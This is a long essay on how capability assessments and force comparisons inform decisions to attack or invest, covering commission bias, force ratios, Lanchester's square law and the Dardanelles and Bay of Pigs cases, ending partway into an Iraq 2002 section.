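# Independent capability assessments before major decisions, and the bias of commissioned comparisons

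## Who decides, who assesses and who commissions

A capability assessment is a written judgement of what a force, a programme or a system can do, usually measured against an opponent, an alternative or a threshold. Armies and governments ask for one before they attack or buy a weapon, and companies ask for one before they buy another company. Recently, such assessments have also been requested for the training of frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The decision tends to be expensive and hard to reverse. Someone usually favours one outcome, and quite often that person also commissions the assessment.

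Suppose a minister of defence is considering a plan for an offensive. She will approve it only if she thinks its chance of success is at least 60 per cent. From what she already knows, she puts that chance at 40 per cent, so without a study she would refuse. The general who drew up the plan wants it to go ahead, and he suggests that somebody study it.

The minister is the *decision-maker*, the person or body that can approve or refuse the action. The general is the *sponsor*, the party that wants the action approved. The *assessor* is whoever carries out the study, such as a team at the staff college. The *commissioner* is whoever orders it, and so sets its question, picks its author or pays for it. We haven't yet said who the commissioner is, but it matters because the team would answer to someone still undecided if the minister ordered the study, and to someone who has already made up his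 mind if the general did.

The general has little to lose by asking. The minister already refuses, so an unfavourable study leaves him where he was, minus the fee, while a study that carries her past 60 per cent gets him his offensive. (Had she started at 70 per cent, he would have done better to keep everyone away from the subject.)

### One party, several roles

One party can hold two or three of these roles, and some official vocabularies combine them. In Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, which defines terms for British government projects, the "sponsoring body" is the driving force behind a programme and also provides the investment decision, so it is both sponsor and decision-maker. In military staff work, the commander both assesses his options and chooses between them. According to the CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, the intelligence officer works out the enemy's capabilities,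 and the commander then studies each of his own lines of action against those capabilities and settles on the best.

*The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for British government analysts, also has four roles but divides the work differently: a commissioner requests the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checking was adequate. The approver signs off the analysis, not the project. One person may fill several roles in a quick or simple job, but the analyst and assurer must always be different people. This rule is good for catching mistakes, but it does much less to guard against a commissioner who wants a particular answer, because the commissioner still sets the requirements and accepts the finished work as fit for purpose, and the scheme has no separate role for a sponsor.

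### Terms of reference and gates

A commissioner shapes an assessment mainly through the *terms of reference*, the written instructions that set its question, assumptions, access and deadline. BetterEvaluation's *Terms of Reference*, a guide for people who manage evaluations, treats the document as the basis of the contract between commissioners and the outside evaluators they hire. Terms of reference usually state the purpose, intended users, key questions, scope and method. The Government Analysis Function's "specification documentation" serves much the same purpose and also records how much checking the commissioner wants.

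For the offensive, the team's terms might be to estimate the chance that the army takes the river crossings within thirty days, assuming that its reserves are at full strength and that the enemy's ally stays out, to interview the planning staff, and to report in three weeks. Each of these terms affects the estimate. Taking the crossings is easier than holding them until winter, and the general may hope for full-strength reserves that the quartermaster doubts he will have. An honest team could follow the terms exactly and arrive at a sound estimate of 65 per cent, but for a question the minister would not have asked. She cannot apply her threshold meaningfully until someone has written down what counts as success.

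A *gate* is a decision point that nobody may pass until a stated assessment exists and the decision-maker has considered it. Project managers use the word a little more loosely. Government Project Delivery defines a gate as the point at which formal governance checks that the decision to invest, as set out in the business case, is still valid. The business case is the written justification, with its benefits, costs, timescales and risks. *Decision Gate (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, adds that each gate has entry and exit criteria and that work continues only if the decision-makers agree.

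The minister's 60 per cent would be an exit criterion of that kind, but either the threshold or the gate could exist without the other. A law could require her to obtain and read a study but still let her attack on a 20 per cent chance. Without a gate, she could keep her 60 per cent threshold and meet it just by feeling more confident. Several gates in a row, each with its own assessment, make a *staged review*, which is now under discussion for the training of frontier AI models.

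### Two things that "commissioned" can mean

Sometimes the party under assessment commissions a report to persuade somebody else. A general, for example, might hire a consultancy, tell it what to examine, and take the result to the minister. A standard form of this in company sales is vendor due diligence, in which the seller hires accountants to examine the business and any buyer may use their report. According to a 2025 article in Corporate Financier, the practice raised ethical issues because auditors were often "marking their own homework" by examining figures that their own firm had audited.

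The reader of such a report knows, or ought to know, that it comes from an interested party, but the sponsor can still gain from it, even if the reader is sensible. Kamenica and Gentzkow show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a model in which a prosecutor wants to convict and a fully rational judge knows it. The prosecutor can still raise the probability of a conviction by choosing how to structure his arguments and which evidence to select. The laws of probability fix only the average of the beliefs that the judge may end up with, so the prosecutor can choose how those beliefs spread around the average.

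Sometimes the decision-maker orders a report on her own plan. If the offensive had been the minister's idea and she asked the staff college whether it would work, she would be decision-maker, sponsor and commissioner, and the college would only assess. She would have no outsider to persuade, and a flattering answer would hurt her before almost anyone else. But the team works for her and can guess what she hopes to read, which could still produce commission bias. This is the systematic difference between what an assessment finds when an interested party commissions it and what it would find otherwise.

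Commercial due diligence is a near parallel in business. A prospective investor orders a study of the company it may buy. The *Commercial due diligence guideline* from ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, says the study gives the investor an independent critique of the main assumptions in the target's business plan. But those are the seller's assumptions, and the critique covers the investor's own wish to buy only if the terms of reference require it.

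A report can also move from one use to the other. A minister might order a study for her own guidance, like it, and take it to a cabinet whose consent she needs. The text is the same, but the cabinet is now the decision-maker because it can still refuse, and she is a sponsor presenting a report she commissioned.

When a minister with no stake orders a study of the general's plan, the case fits neither description and looks like the sound one. Even then, the assessor has to learn the plan from the general.

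### What the assessor has to judge

Abbot Smith's *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, an essay for American intelligence analysts, addresses that last difficulty. Smith defines a capability as a course of action, or a faculty for development, that lies within the capacity of whoever is in question. He separates gross capabilities, which leave opposition out of account, from net capabilities, which include it. China's ability to commit and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina was a gross capability, while its ability to take the island of Quemoy if only Chinese Nationalist forces resisted was a net one. The minister's 60 per cent concerns a net capability, because the chance of success depends on the opposition as well as on the army's ability to move four divisions to the river.

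Smith describes a dispute over who should make the net estimate. Military authorities objected when intelligence analysts proposed to weigh American forces against foreign ones. They argued that the analysts had not seen the war plans and had no means of running war games, and that judging the success of a counteraction was the commander's job. More generally, a net assessment of an offensive requires the plan, which the sponsor holds, so the people best informed about it tend to be those closest to him. Smith thought the obstacle somewhat exaggerated. In four situations out of five, he supposed, experienced military men with only a general knowledge of the plans would do about as well as an elaborate war game. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, but if it is roughly right, an outsider with modest access can still produce a usable assessment.

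A capability assessment estimates what an opponent can do, while a forecast of his intentions estimates what he will do. According to *Intelligence Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, the forecast is less reliable because intentions exist only in the opponent's mind, whereas estimating capabilities is largely a matter of interpreting facts. He may hide his intentions, keep several options open, change his mind, or not have decided yet. He also acts on his own estimate of what he can do, which may differ from anyone else's.

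In practice, assessing capabilities involves guessing how the enemy will behave. Whether an offensive succeeds depends partly on whether the enemy holds his ground or withdraws, so any net figure includes a guess about which he will do. Smith admits that even a bare list of capabilities needs such guesses, because a complete list would be endless and its compilers have to leave out what they think unlikely. For example, he notes that Britain could conquer Iceland, but no American estimate includes this. Terms of reference can at best require the assessor to state which behaviour the figure assumes.

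Cost estimates and legal opinions are easier to keep apart from the capability assessment. A cost estimate covers the money, lives and time the offensive would take, and a legal opinion covers whether the government may launch it. Either could be favourable even if the attack has no hope of working. Decision-makers combine them with the capability assessment only when they decide whether to attack. Friedman (2019) argues in *War and Chance* that nobody can logically support a foreign policy decision without believing that its chances of success are large enough for the expected benefits to exceed the expected costs. The capability assessment provides the chances of success, and the cost estimate provides part of the expected costs.

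### Two errors and their prices

The assessment should help the minister avoid two errors: approving what will fail, and refusing what would succeed. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), an economics paper on how organisations choose projects, Sah and Stiglitz call refusing a good project a Type I error and approving a bad one a Type II error.

The two rarely cost the same. A failed offensive costs soldiers, equipment and ground. A missed success costs whatever the offensive would have won, and part of that may still be there in the spring. The minister's threshold shows how she weighs one against the other. Let *G* be what she gains from a success and *L* what she loses from a failure, both compared with staying put. At a chance *p* of success, the attack is worth

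*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

to her, and this comes to zero when *p*/(1 − *p*) = *L*/*G*. Her break-even point is 60 per cent, so *L*/*G* is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She treats a failed attack as one and a half times as bad as a missed success. Put *G* at 2 and *L* at 3, and at her present 40 per cent the attack is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, which is why she refuses.

Medicine uses the same rule, often with the weights reversed. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) describe a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. The odds at 20 per cent are one to four, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 50 per cent would mean he thought the two errors equally bad.

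The general may weigh victory and defeat differently from the minister. If victory would make his name and defeat would fall mostly on others, his threshold for attacking might be a 35 per cent chance of success. At a 40 per cent chance he would then attack and the minister would not, even if they agreed on all the military facts. A verdict such as "the plan is feasible" is therefore a poor assessment, because it depends on somebody's threshold and the minister cannot tell whose. If the assessor states the chance of success instead, she can weigh the outcomes herself.

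Requiring more approvals does not remove both errors either. In *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz compare an organisation in which two reviewers must approve a project in turn with one in which either of two reviewers can approve it. Requiring both approvals admits fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. In an invented example, 40 of 100 plans like the minister's would succeed and 60 would fail, and a reviewer approves 80 per cent of the good plans and 30 per cent of the bad. One reviewer rejects 8 good plans and approves 18 bad ones. If a second reviewer of equal skill, judging independently, must also approve each plan, the pair reject about 14 good plans and approve about 5 bad ones.

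Whether a second review helps depends on how heavily each error is weighted. If a missed success counts as 1 and a failed attack as 1.5, the second review reduces total harm from 35 to 22.5. Under the biopsy patient's weights, where a missed success is four times as bad as a wrongful approval, it raises total harm from 50 to 63. These figures assume that the second reviewer judges the case independently. A reviewer who just agrees with the first report adds little except some delay.

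## What a comparison of forces measures and how well it predicts

The minister's threshold of 60 per cent is useful only if somebody can estimate the offensive's chance of success. Methods for estimating it compare the two sides. One of the oldest is in the first chapter of Sun Tzu's *Art of War*, a Chinese treatise usually dated to around the fifth century BC. Sun Tzu wrote that a ruler should settle seven questions before a war: which sovereign has his people behind him, which general is abler, which side the weather and ground favour, which side enforces discipline more strictly, which army is stronger, whose officers and men are better trained, and which side rewards and punishes more consistently. He claimed he could forecast victory or defeat from the answers.

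Only one of the seven questions is about the strength of the army, and Sun Tzu doesn't say how much weight to give each one. If the minister's side is ahead on four questions and behind on three, she still has to decide how much an able general is worth against bad ground. Two advisers who agreed on all seven answers could give her opposite advice. The US Army still uses a method of this kind. *Combat Power Analysis is Combat Power Density* (Zanella, 2012) describes how its planners go through the elements of combat power, such as firepower and leadership, and note which side has the advantage in each.

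### Force ratios and the three-to-one rule

A force ratio replaces the list with a single number, the attacker's strength divided by the defender's. According to the best-known rule, an attacker needs a ratio of three to one to succeed. The Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies historical battles, knows of no original statement of the rule. But *An Examination of Force Ratios* (Christian 2019), a US Army staff college monograph, cites a history of the First World War that traces it to German doctrine in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. The Germans applied it to a defender whose training, equipment and morale equalled the attacker's, a condition that people who quote the rule today usually leave out.

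*Mastering the Correlation of Forces*, by Pires, Lusiani and Shawlinski, reproduces a table of force ratios from the Army's 2024 planning manual. By the table's ratios, an attacker should have 3 to 1 against a prepared position and 2.5 to 1 against a hasty one. A defender in a prepared position can manage with 1 to 3, and a force that only needs to delay the enemy with 1 to 6. The lead element of a penetration needs 18 to 1. The Dupuy Institute found no empirical support for a similar table in the Army's 2014 manual, and could not tell whether its ratios referred to men, firepower or combat power in general.

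The ratio also depends on where the planner measures it. Suppose two armies have twelve divisions each, spread evenly over four sectors. The overall ratio is 1 to 1, and by the rule neither side should attack. But one side could leave a single division in each of three sectors and send the other nine against the enemy's three in the fourth. It would then have 3 to 1 where it attacked and 1 to 3 everywhere else, which by the manual's figures is just enough to hold prepared positions. This assumes the enemy doesn't notice and move. Barham, in *What is Relative About Combat Power?*, accepts that an overall comparison has some use but thinks the critical one is at the decisive point, which the planner has to identify first.

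### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British aeronautical engineer, wanted to measure the advantage of concentrated fire. As Christian recounts, he thought that ancient battles had been fought roughly man for man, because about equal numbers from each side could reach each other at once, even when one army was larger. Magazine rifles, machine guns and artillery changed this. If every soldier can fire at any enemy, the larger side can have several men fire at each opponent, and its advantage grows as the smaller side shrinks.

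Lanchester published the mathematics in *Aircraft in Warfare* in 1916. Let *R* and *B* be the numbers of Red and Blue soldiers still fighting. If each Blue soldier puts *b* Reds out of action per hour, and each Red soldier *r* Blues, then

d*R*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*rR*.

From these equations, *rR*² and *bB*² both fall at the rate 2*rbRB*, so the difference between them stays constant throughout the fight. Whichever side starts with the larger quantity therefore still has soldiers when the other has none. Because only the number of soldiers is squared, an army half the size of its opponent needs soldiers who are four times as effective to match it.

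Suppose Red has 1,000 soldiers and Blue has 700, and a Blue soldier is *e* times as effective as a Red one. Red's strength under the law is 1,000², or 1,000,000. Blue's is 700² × *e*, or 490,000*e*. At *e* = 2.0, Blue's strength is 980,000, so Red wins with about 141 survivors, the square root of the remaining 20,000. At *e* = 2.1, Blue's strength is 1,029,000, so Blue wins with about 118 survivors, the square root of 29,000/2.1.

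| Effectiveness of a Blue soldier (Red = 1) | Blue's strength (Red = 1,000,000) | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 735,000 | Red | 515 |
| 1.9 | 931,000 | Red | 263 |
| 2.0 | 980,000 | Red | 141 |
| 2.1 | 1,029,000 | Blue | 118 |
| 2.2 | 1,078,000 | Blue | 188 |
| 2.5 | 1,225,000 | Blue | 300 |

The predicted winner changes at about 2.04. Red's staff could count every soldier on both sides correctly and still name the wrong winner because they estimated one coefficient 5 per cent too low. That coefficient has to cover training, weapons, ground, ammunition and morale, and I doubt anyone could estimate it to within 5 per cent before the fighting starts.

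Suppose that Red is the minister's army and that her assessor considers every value of *e* between 1.8 and 2.2 equally likely. Red wins if *e* is below 2.04, so its chance of winning is 60 per cent, which just meets her threshold for attacking. If the assessor moves the whole range up by 0.1, Red's chance falls to 35 per cent and she refuses the attack.

The choice of equation can also change the predicted winner. If the soldiers could fight only in single combat, as in Lanchester's description of ancient war, a Blue soldier with *e* = 2.0 would defeat two Reds on average. Blue would lose 500 men in destroying Red's 1,000 and win with 200 left. Under the square law, Red would win with the same inputs.

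In 1954 J. H. Engel fitted the square law closely to the daily American troop strengths on Iwo Jima. But he estimated the coefficients from the records of that battle, which a minister deciding beforehand would not have.

### Correlation of forces

Soviet staffs used weighted comparisons on a much larger scale. To calculate what they called the *correlation of forces and means*, they gave each type of unit or weapon a value for its quality, added up the values for each side in each sector, and compared the ratio with the norm for the planned operation.

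The US Army's own spreadsheet calculator works in much the same way. The planner enters the number of units of each type, their current strength as a percentage, and a "force equivalent", which is the relative weight of that type. The spreadsheet multiplies the three and adds up the results for each side. According to Zanella, the Army designed the method for opponents with Soviet doctrine and equipment and last updated its data in 2000. The Army had since reorganised, and its likely opponents had abandoned Soviet doctrine. The Dupuy Institute describes a 2012 version but could not establish how the Army had arrived at its scores.

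Pires and colleagues give an example in which three light infantry battalions attack one armoured battalion. Counting battalions gives the attacker a 3 to 1 advantage, which is the ratio the manual recommends. If an infantry battalion has a weight of 1.0 and an armoured battalion a weight of 4.0, the ratio is 3 to 4, or 0.75 to 1, and the attacker is outmatched. They made up the 4.0 for illustration, but in the calculator they describe, the planner chooses the weights using military judgement. If the armoured battalion had a weight of 3.0 instead, the two sides would be equal.

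Zanella also points out that the Army's comparison of the elements of combat power, which resembles Sun Tzu's questions, has no effect on the calculator's result. A staff could conclude that the enemy has much better leaders and then report a force ratio that doesn't reflect this.

### Net assessment and its office

All of these methods compare forces that might meet in battle, usually as they stand at one moment. *Net assessment* compares two countries over years, including trends in their forces, doctrine and weaknesses. It is broader than Smith's net capability, which concerns a single course of action.

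The Pentagon had an Office of Net Assessment for half a century. Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked there, describes its history in an article for CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger agreed in 1973 to set up the office, which was to give the secretary of defence independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including where each side had the advantage, how that was changing, and where problems and opportunities might arise. Andrew Marshall, its first director, stayed until January 2015.

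A force comparison would set American bombers against Soviet bombers or air defences. Marshall was also interested in what the American bombers made the Soviet Union spend. It had very long borders and greatly feared air attack, so an American bomber force could lead it to spend money on air defence that might otherwise have gone to tanks. He also argued that the CIA understated the share of the Soviet economy that went to the armed forces. If he was right, the Soviet army was no smaller than the counts showed, but it would be harder for Moscow to maintain.

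The office also partly answered the military objection that Smith reported. Because it belonged to the Pentagon, it was more likely than the CIA to see American war plans. But its director advised the secretary and his deputy, and had no weapons programme of his own to defend.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed on 13 March 2025. The memo reassigned its staff and cancelled related contracts (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). Lubin's *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan* (2025) reports a claimed saving of more than $20 million a year. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought the motive was at least partly political, citing a Pentagon post the day after the order that accused the office of taking part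 in the "Russian collusion hoax".

The closure was partly reversed. A Pentagon spokesman had already suggested that the office would reopen with a new focus, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025). In October 2025 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it, and its budget is now smaller than before the closure. The June edition of the Department of Defense's list of key officials (2026) gives the director's post as disestablished on 13 March 2025, and the department still listed Net Assessment among its former positions in August 2026. Most likely the office exists again but its head no longer has Marshall's rank, though the list may be out of date.

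The office's judgements are hard to evaluate because much of its work is secret and Marshall wanted it to diagnose a competition rather than forecast particular events.

### How well comparisons have predicted

Force ratios are easier to check against history. In 1984 Trevor Dupuy's research organisation compiled a database of battles from 1600 to 1973 for the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency, which then compared the two sides' manpower with the outcomes. According to the Dupuy Institute, attackers who outnumbered defenders by at least 3 to 1 won 74 per cent of the time. Attackers with lower ratios, down to being outnumbered 1.5 to 1, won between 58 and 63 per cent of the time. Only 106 of the 598 attackers had at least a 3 to 1 advantage.

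Attackers with a three-to-one advantage had a success rate 11 to 16 percentage points higher. That advantage is useful, but the three-to-one rule fails badly as a minimum requirement, because an attacker who waited for it would have turned down a great many battles that attackers usually won.

But these figures may understate how much numbers matter, because commanders chose which battles to fight. Dupuy observed that a battle usually takes place only if both sides think they have some chance. A commander who attacked with 1.5 to 1 often had a reason, such as better troops or the prospect of surprise. Dupuy thought surprise could multiply a force's strength by between 1.5 and 2.5, and a factor of two would have given that commander the equivalent of 3 to 1. Commanders at 1.5 to 1 who had no such advantage tended not to attack, so the database doesn't show how they would have fared. If the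 minister's general has 1.5 to 1 and no such advantage, his chance of success is probably worse than 58 per cent.

In *Military Power* (2004), the American political scientist Stephen Biddle checked how often the side with the larger economy, population, army or military budget had won wars between states since 1900. These standard measures predicted the winner hardly better than a coin toss. But states choose their wars, and a weak state that expects to lose will often give way without fighting, so the test excludes many of the cases in which the stronger state got what it wanted.

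Biddle's explanation was that the outcome depends heavily on how an army uses its forces, including its use of cover, dispersion, suppressive fire, and reserves held in depth. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British had a large superiority in tanks and aircraft but failed to break through a deep German defence near Caen. Biddle also reran a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War on a computer. American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis prepared their positions properly, even though neither side's weapons had changed. If he is right, the most important input can't be counted from satellite photographs.

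The best-known recent failure is the early 2022 estimates about Kyiv. Fox News reported that General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, had told members of Congress in closed briefings that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion, and that 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers could die. Russia invaded on 24 February. Its troops reached the suburbs but failed to take the city, and had left the region by early April.

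A local shortage of Russian troops does not explain this. In a 2022 study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues put the Russian advantage north of Kyiv at about 12 to 1, four times the ratio in the rule. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, told a Senate committee in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. Sun Tzu's first question was whether the people stood behind their ruler, and none of the spreadsheets includes that factor.

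Milley reportedly said that Kyiv *could* fall, and a single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong, especially one that nobody stated. Still, the episode ran contrary to the Marine Corps doctrine that capabilities are easier to judge than intentions. American intelligence correctly said in public that Russia was about to invade, but it was much less successful in judging how the two armies would perform.

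### What a poor predictor is good for

Christian concludes that force ratios are invalid and may constrain how planners think. Their record as predictions gives a good deal of support to the stronger view that they are worthless.

But the minister has to decide about the offensive anyway, and without a calculation she may get only the general's word that it will work, which she can either trust or not. If his staff write down three battalions at 1.0 against one at 4.0, she can ask where the 4.0 came from, and somebody who has fought against armour can tell her it should be 2.5. Two staffs that disagree about the attack may find that they disagree only about that weight, and can then argue about it. Barham thinks a force ratio can help a planner judge whether he has enough strength to attack, though it doesn't show him how to do it.

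This only works if the minister sees the inputs. In 2009 the Obama administration received an Army estimate that Afghanistan needed 40,000 more soldiers, spent three months on its own assessment, and sent 30,000. Zanella attributes part of the trouble to the Army's models, which produce a gross total but no account of what the soldiers would do. Such a total is harder to dispute than a general's opinion when the calculations behind it are missing, and it is no more reliable.

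A sponsor could also influence the answer through the inputs. A general who wants his offensive can set the enemy's effectiveness at 2.0 when 2.1 would be just as defensible, perhaps without noticing that he has favored his own plan. He doesn't have to falsify the count of soldiers, which others can check. The minister would do better to ask her assessor for the value at which the verdict changes, 2.04 in the example, and then ask people who have seen the enemy fight whether they would put its effectiveness above or below that value.

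## Written assessments before decisions to attack

A large part of the case for requiring a written assessment before an attack is that the minister can ask which figure would change the verdict only if somebody has written the figures down. A general who explains his offensive in person may be assuming that the enemy's reserves will take four days to arrive, and never mention it. If he has to write ten pages, he will probably include that assumption, and others can dispute it. The assessment also stays on file, and the general has a reason to be careful because he knows that somebody may later compare it with what happened. The minister can then prevent some bad attacks by refusing plans whose assumptions fail under scrutiny.

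Writing also makes it easier to separate knowledge from judgement. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, gives the example of an analyst studying an aerial photograph. The analyst knows where the aircraft was when it took the picture, but he only infers that the airfield below is military, from evidence that makes him perhaps 90 per cent certain. The two claims can sound alike in conversation, but a reader can stop at each sentence and ask which kind it is.

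None of this stops an attack unless somebody checks the assumptions and the decision-maker acts on the result. There is some experimental evidence on the last point from Friedman, who drew partly on studies with hundreds of national security professionals and found that explicit probabilities made decision-makers more cautious about risking lives and resources. Historical cases are harder to interpret because governments mostly hold inquiries after disasters. When a minister decides against a bad attack because of an assessment, there is usually no inquiry. The cases below can therefore show how the requirement fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it works.

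### The Dardanelles, 1915

The Dardanelles is the strait that leads from the Aegean towards Istanbul, then the Ottoman capital. Early in 1915 British and French warships tried to force their way through it without an army. After they failed in March, the Allies landed troops on the Gallipoli peninsula in April. The last troops left in January 1916. The decision to begin lay with the War Council, a small committee of British ministers that senior officers attended as advisers.

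According to the British official history, *History of the Great War Military Operation Gallipoli*, the War Office and the Admiralty had realised from the outset that taking the Dardanelles strait would require troops. The War Council discussed an attack in November 1914 and put it aside for lack of troops. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, said he had none to spare, and by January 1915 the plan was to use ships alone.

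A commission of inquiry reported in March 1917. According to *The Dardanelles*, a newspaper summary from that month, it found that the War Council was probably so taken with how success would affect the war that it neglected to find out whether a purely naval attack was advisable. The commission also regretted that ministers had accepted Kitchener's word that no troops were available, since an investigation would have shown that some were. Kitchener agreed in mid-February to send a large force, but then delayed it.

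The people best placed to write an assessment of the Dardanelles plan were never asked for one. The admirals might have corrected the ministers, but Lord Fisher, the professional head of the navy, explained that he and his colleagues attended as experts who spoke only when asked, and that nobody had asked them about the plan. The commission thought they should have spoken anyway. According to the International Churchill Society's (2008) review of the inquiry, Kitchener, on the army's side, never discussed the plan with his own General Staff, and no joint naval and military staff existed to investigate it.

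A General Staff paper would probably have told the two departments little that they didn't know, but it would have put their view before ministers without an admiral having to interrupt a minister. It might also have covered what to do if the ships failed. According to a 2017 article from the International Churchill Society, Commodore de Bartolomé, Churchill's naval secretary, told the commission that he would have preferred a combined operation but had supported a gradual bombardment provided the government could call it off. When the bombardment failed, the government landed an army. An attack that the government wants to be able to call off needs a written statement of the result that would end it.

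Secrecy gave ministers a reason to avoid written assessments. Churchill testified that he had often heard Cabinet members say they did not wish to be told of the matter, as the fewer who knew the better (Hongkong Daily Press, *DARDANELLES FAILURE*, 1917). This is a fair objection to requiring written assessments at all. If surprise is worth as much as Dupuy thought, a leaked assessment could do more harm than the errors it corrected, but ministers who prefer not to know about a plan cannot check it.

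The commission's findings also call for some caution. Brucker (1995) argues in *The first report of the Dardanelles Commission and the miswriting of history* that the commissioners lacked documentary evidence and could not hear every witness, that censors cut the report, and that historians have followed it too readily in blaming individuals.

### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

In April 1961 some 1,200 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs on Cuba's south coast to overthrow Fidel Castro. They surrendered on the third day. This time the military had assessed the CIA's plan in writing beforehand. On 28 January President Kennedy told the Defense Department to review it, and six days later the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent their evaluation to Robert McNamara, the defence secretary.

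The State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* clearly shows how writing exposes assumptions. The landing force had about 826 men on the ground, only 18 of them with logistic duties. They had received no amphibious training, and the plan provided for none. Their supplies would fail against moderate, determined resistance. The air strikes should succeed if they achieved surprise and if the CIA had correctly estimated Castro's air defences, but they could fail if the Cubans had jets. Without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead.

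The Chiefs had put in writing one of the assumptions that later proved wrong. The Cubans did have jets, and according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a historians' digest of the documents, Castro's T-33 jet trainers were particularly effective against the exiles' bombers.

They had also been frank about where their information came from. It was second- and third-hand, and what they knew about the brigade came from a single briefing on 31 January, so they asked for an independent inspection. Three officers spent four days at the training base in Guatemala at the end of February. Their report put the odds against surprise at 85 to 15, and its air section added that without surprise the attack would fail, because one Cuban aircraft with machine guns could sink most of the invasion force. Together those two judgements cap the chance of success at 15 per cent. Yet when the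 Chiefs forwarded the report on 10 March, they told McNamara that the plan could be expected to achieve initial success. All this comes from the inquiry that Kennedy ordered afterwards, General Maxwell Taylor's Cuba Study Group, whose memoranda of June 1961 appear in the State Department's volume on Cuba. (In the Study Group's view the landing did achieve tactical surprise. It failed anyway.)

The assumptions were on paper and somebody had tested them, but people most often repeated a phrase from near the end of the evaluation, where the Chiefs gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success".

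Friedman has collected accounts of how people understood the phrase "fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said he had meant it as a warning, much as a C is a "fair" mark on a test, and that the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. McNamara recalled reading it that way too. General Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps and one of the Chiefs, said the plan should have accomplished its mission. The plan's supporters quoted the phrase in their briefing papers, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan. These recollections date from after the failure, when people might well prefer to have been doubtful, but they differ too much for the phrase to have had a definite meaning.

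Interpretations of the phrase vary as much among people with no reputation to protect. At a forecasting workshop described in *vague verbiage in forecasting*, the trainer asked participants what probability they would give a "fair chance". Their answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent, with a median of 60. The minister who will attack at 60 per cent would approve the attack on the median interpretation but not on Gray's.

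The word "ultimate" was a second problem, because the Chiefs had separated initial military success, which they viewed favourably, from the overthrow of Castro, which depended on the Cuban population. One witness remembered this distinction correctly, telling the Study Group that the Chiefs gave the force a reasonable chance of establishing a lodgment but left ultimate success to uprisings (State Department, *Memorandum for the Record*, document 176). Someone who remembered only the reasonable chance would have thought the whole enterprise much more likely to succeed than it was.

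### A different landing

The Chiefs' "fair chance" assessment also concerned a different plan, a landing near the town of Trinidad, about 100 miles east of the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy rejected that plan on 11 March as too "spectacular", and the CIA produced three alternatives, which the Chiefs received on 14 March. They reported the next day that the Bay of Pigs was the best of the three, but that none was as likely to succeed as Trinidad. According to the Study Group, some senior civilians overlooked this preference for Trinidad, including McNamara, to whom the Chiefs had addressed it.

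They considered the changing plan together four more times, each time looking at only part of it. The final version reached them on 15 April, two days before the landing, and they did not review it. When the Study Group asked McNamara what the estimated probability of success had been, he replied that it had changed as the plan changed (State Department, *Memorandum for the Record*, document 199).

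Moving the landing from Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs also changed the terrain available for a retreat. According to the February evaluation, a force driven from Trinidad would retreat into the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. The Bay of Pigs lay in swampland, and the brigade had received no guerrilla training as a unit since November. The Study Group nevertheless found that the guerrilla option had greatly influenced Kennedy and his senior officials when they approved the landing. According to the State Department's summary, however, the CIA's Richard Bissell told Kennedy on 29 March that a defeated force would have to be withdrawn. A CIA article on the agency's internal inquiry cites a historian's view that the White House and the CIA had incompatible ideas of the likely outcome. A new evaluation would have had to state whether the brigade would be retreating into mountains or swamp.

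Officials worked largely from oral briefings. They received papers at the start of a meeting and handed them back at the end, and few people kept records. The Study Group thought this explained why individual Chiefs understood important features of the operation differently.

One clear written assessment arrived shortly before the decision, but it was wrong. On 13 April Colonel Jack Hawkins, who ran the paramilitary side of the project, cabled from Nicaragua that he shared the brigade commanders' confidence that they could overthrow Castro. According to the State Department's summary, the telegram largely allayed Kennedy's remaining doubts.

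### Iraq, 2002

In September 2002, with a vote on war due the next month, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. Such estimates are the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessments. They often take months, but the agencies compiled this one and its public version in weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

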